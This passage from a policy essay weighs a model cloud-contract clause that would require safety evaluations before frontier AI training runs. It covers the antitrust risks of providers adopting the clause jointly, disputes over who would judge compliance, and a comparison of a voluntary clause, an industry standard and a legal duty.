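A chip shortage would make it harder for a developer to switch providers, but a more lasting reason to stay is that the clause demands fairly little. A developer that already publishes a safety framework and works with outside evaluators would be unlikely to switch just to avoid sending a few documents. For the same reason, the clause would barely change how such a developer behaves. Stricter conditions would change more, but they would also give it a better reason to leave.

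Developers can also use their own machines, as Google and Meta do. Heim and colleagues would apply their rules to these companies too, so they couldn't avoid the rules by calling their training internal. Egan and Heim thought covering them would probably need a new executive order in the US.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) found that training spread over many sites could weaken rules that rely on large, visible clusters, and recommended countermeasures.

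The clause would also not cover dangerous models below the threshold. Egan and Heim accept this and would leave specialised models, such as those that could help design chemical weapons, to other safeguards. Goemans and colleagues similarly treat rules for cloud services as one of several layers, alongside rules for AI companies and AI agents.

### Could providers adopt it together?

If Amazon, Microsoft and Google all adopted the clause, a developer would have far fewer cloud providers to choose from. But competitors that agree on whom to supply, and on what terms, may break competition law even if they mean well.

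A lawsuit from September 2026 illustrates the problem. On 12 September, Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down together, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued all four companies in federal court in California. They claim that the companies made an illegal agreement that will give subscribers less for their money (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

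The subscribers don't object if a company slows down on its own or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), if the companies ask the government for regulation. On that reasoning, one provider could adopt the model clause, and Congress could make it law, but three providers that adopted it together might have an antitrust problem.

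It is too early to say whether the subscribers are right about the law. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in late October they were still trying to stop SpaceXAI from moving its part of the case to private arbitration. They may also struggle to prove that a few public statements amounted to an agreement. It would be much easier to prove an agreement among three cloud companies that had signed a standard.

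The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a deal between competitors to restrict output. The model clause is probably safer, because a developer that met its conditions could train as fast as it liked. But the providers would still have agreed to refuse service to a competitor that didn't meet the conditions.

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from competition law so that they can slow down together, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). Some senators tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading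 companies would use the combination to keep competitors out.

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that officials are more relaxed about narrow cooperation. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said legitimate safety work needs no antitrust exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. In 2014 the department and the Federal Trade Commission said companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks. That statement doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of AI development or the release of new models.

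Providers could therefore probably warn each other about customers who evade identity checks, although Egan and Heim wanted the government to publish guidance first. They also suggested a form of encryption that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest. A joint decision to cut off a developer would be much riskier. It would be safer for an independent body to publish a model clause and for each provider to decide separately whether to use it. The providers could also ask the Justice Department to review the plan in advance.

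Smaller AI companies have their own reasons to worry about joint action. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* quotes David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models, who thinks an industry-wide freeze would let whoever had the strongest model dominate the market. He estimates his institute's model is about six months behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's best. The model clause wouldn't freeze development, and an evaluation would cost little compared with a 100,000-chip training run. But a startup without a safety framework would have to do more work than Anthropic to comply with a rule that larger competitors had chosen.

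### Who would judge the developer?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft would apply the clause to companies that compete with them. Their cloud contracts already cause disputes. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* describes a case in which ChatGPT users accused Microsoft of undermining OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud. The judge dismissed their antitrust claim but didn't let Microsoft force the dispute into arbitration.

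Under the model clause, the evaluator would test the developer's model and the arbitrator would settle disputes, so the provider wouldn't decide whether the model was safe. The provider could still abuse its power by rejecting a good evaluator for a trivial reason. It could largely avoid suspicion of this by publishing a list of acceptable evaluators and using the same list for its own models.

This division of work also helps answer the objection that providers lack expertise. Google tests its own frontier models and presumably understands the results. A company that mainly rents out chips may have nobody who can judge whether a model would help a terrorist, but it can check that a report comes from an approved evaluator.

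Egan and Heim worry that government officials would know less than the companies they regulate and might end up serving those companies' interests. They recommend bringing in outside researchers and paying rewards to employees who report violations. The rewards seem especially useful because providers usually acted on information from outsiders in the documented cut-offs.

### A clause, a standard or a law?

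| | Voluntary clause | Industry standard | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | One provider's customers | Customers of the providers that join | Customers of every provider under the law, and possibly developers with their own machines |
| How a developer could avoid it | Rent elsewhere | Rent from a provider that hasn't joined | Train in a country without the rule |
| Main legal risk | A developer sues for breach of contract | Competition law | Companies challenge the law in court |
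| Who sets the conditions | The provider | Competitors or an independent body | Legislators and regulators |
| How soon it could start | Probably within months, for new contracts | Probably a year or more | Probably several years |

A voluntary clause is the weakest option but the easiest to try. A single provider could add it to new contracts and find out what the evaluations cost, how often customers objected and whether any left. An industry standard would cover more developers, but it would raise the most legal problems of the three unless the government approved it. A legal duty would probably take the longest to establish, but it would be the hardest for developers to avoid.

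Congress could instead regulate developers directly, so it isn't obvious why such a law should involve cloud providers at all. Heim and colleagues answer that providers would add to direct regulation rather than replace it. A provider's own records could expose a developer that failed to report a training run, and the provider can deny the developer computing power.

This suggests a fairly small role for the provider. The law could make the developer responsible for testing its model, and require the provider only to check for a valid evaluation before supplying the chips. Airlines similarly check passengers' identities and refuse boarding to people who break the rules, without writing those rules. Google and Meta would still need a government inspector for their own data centres.
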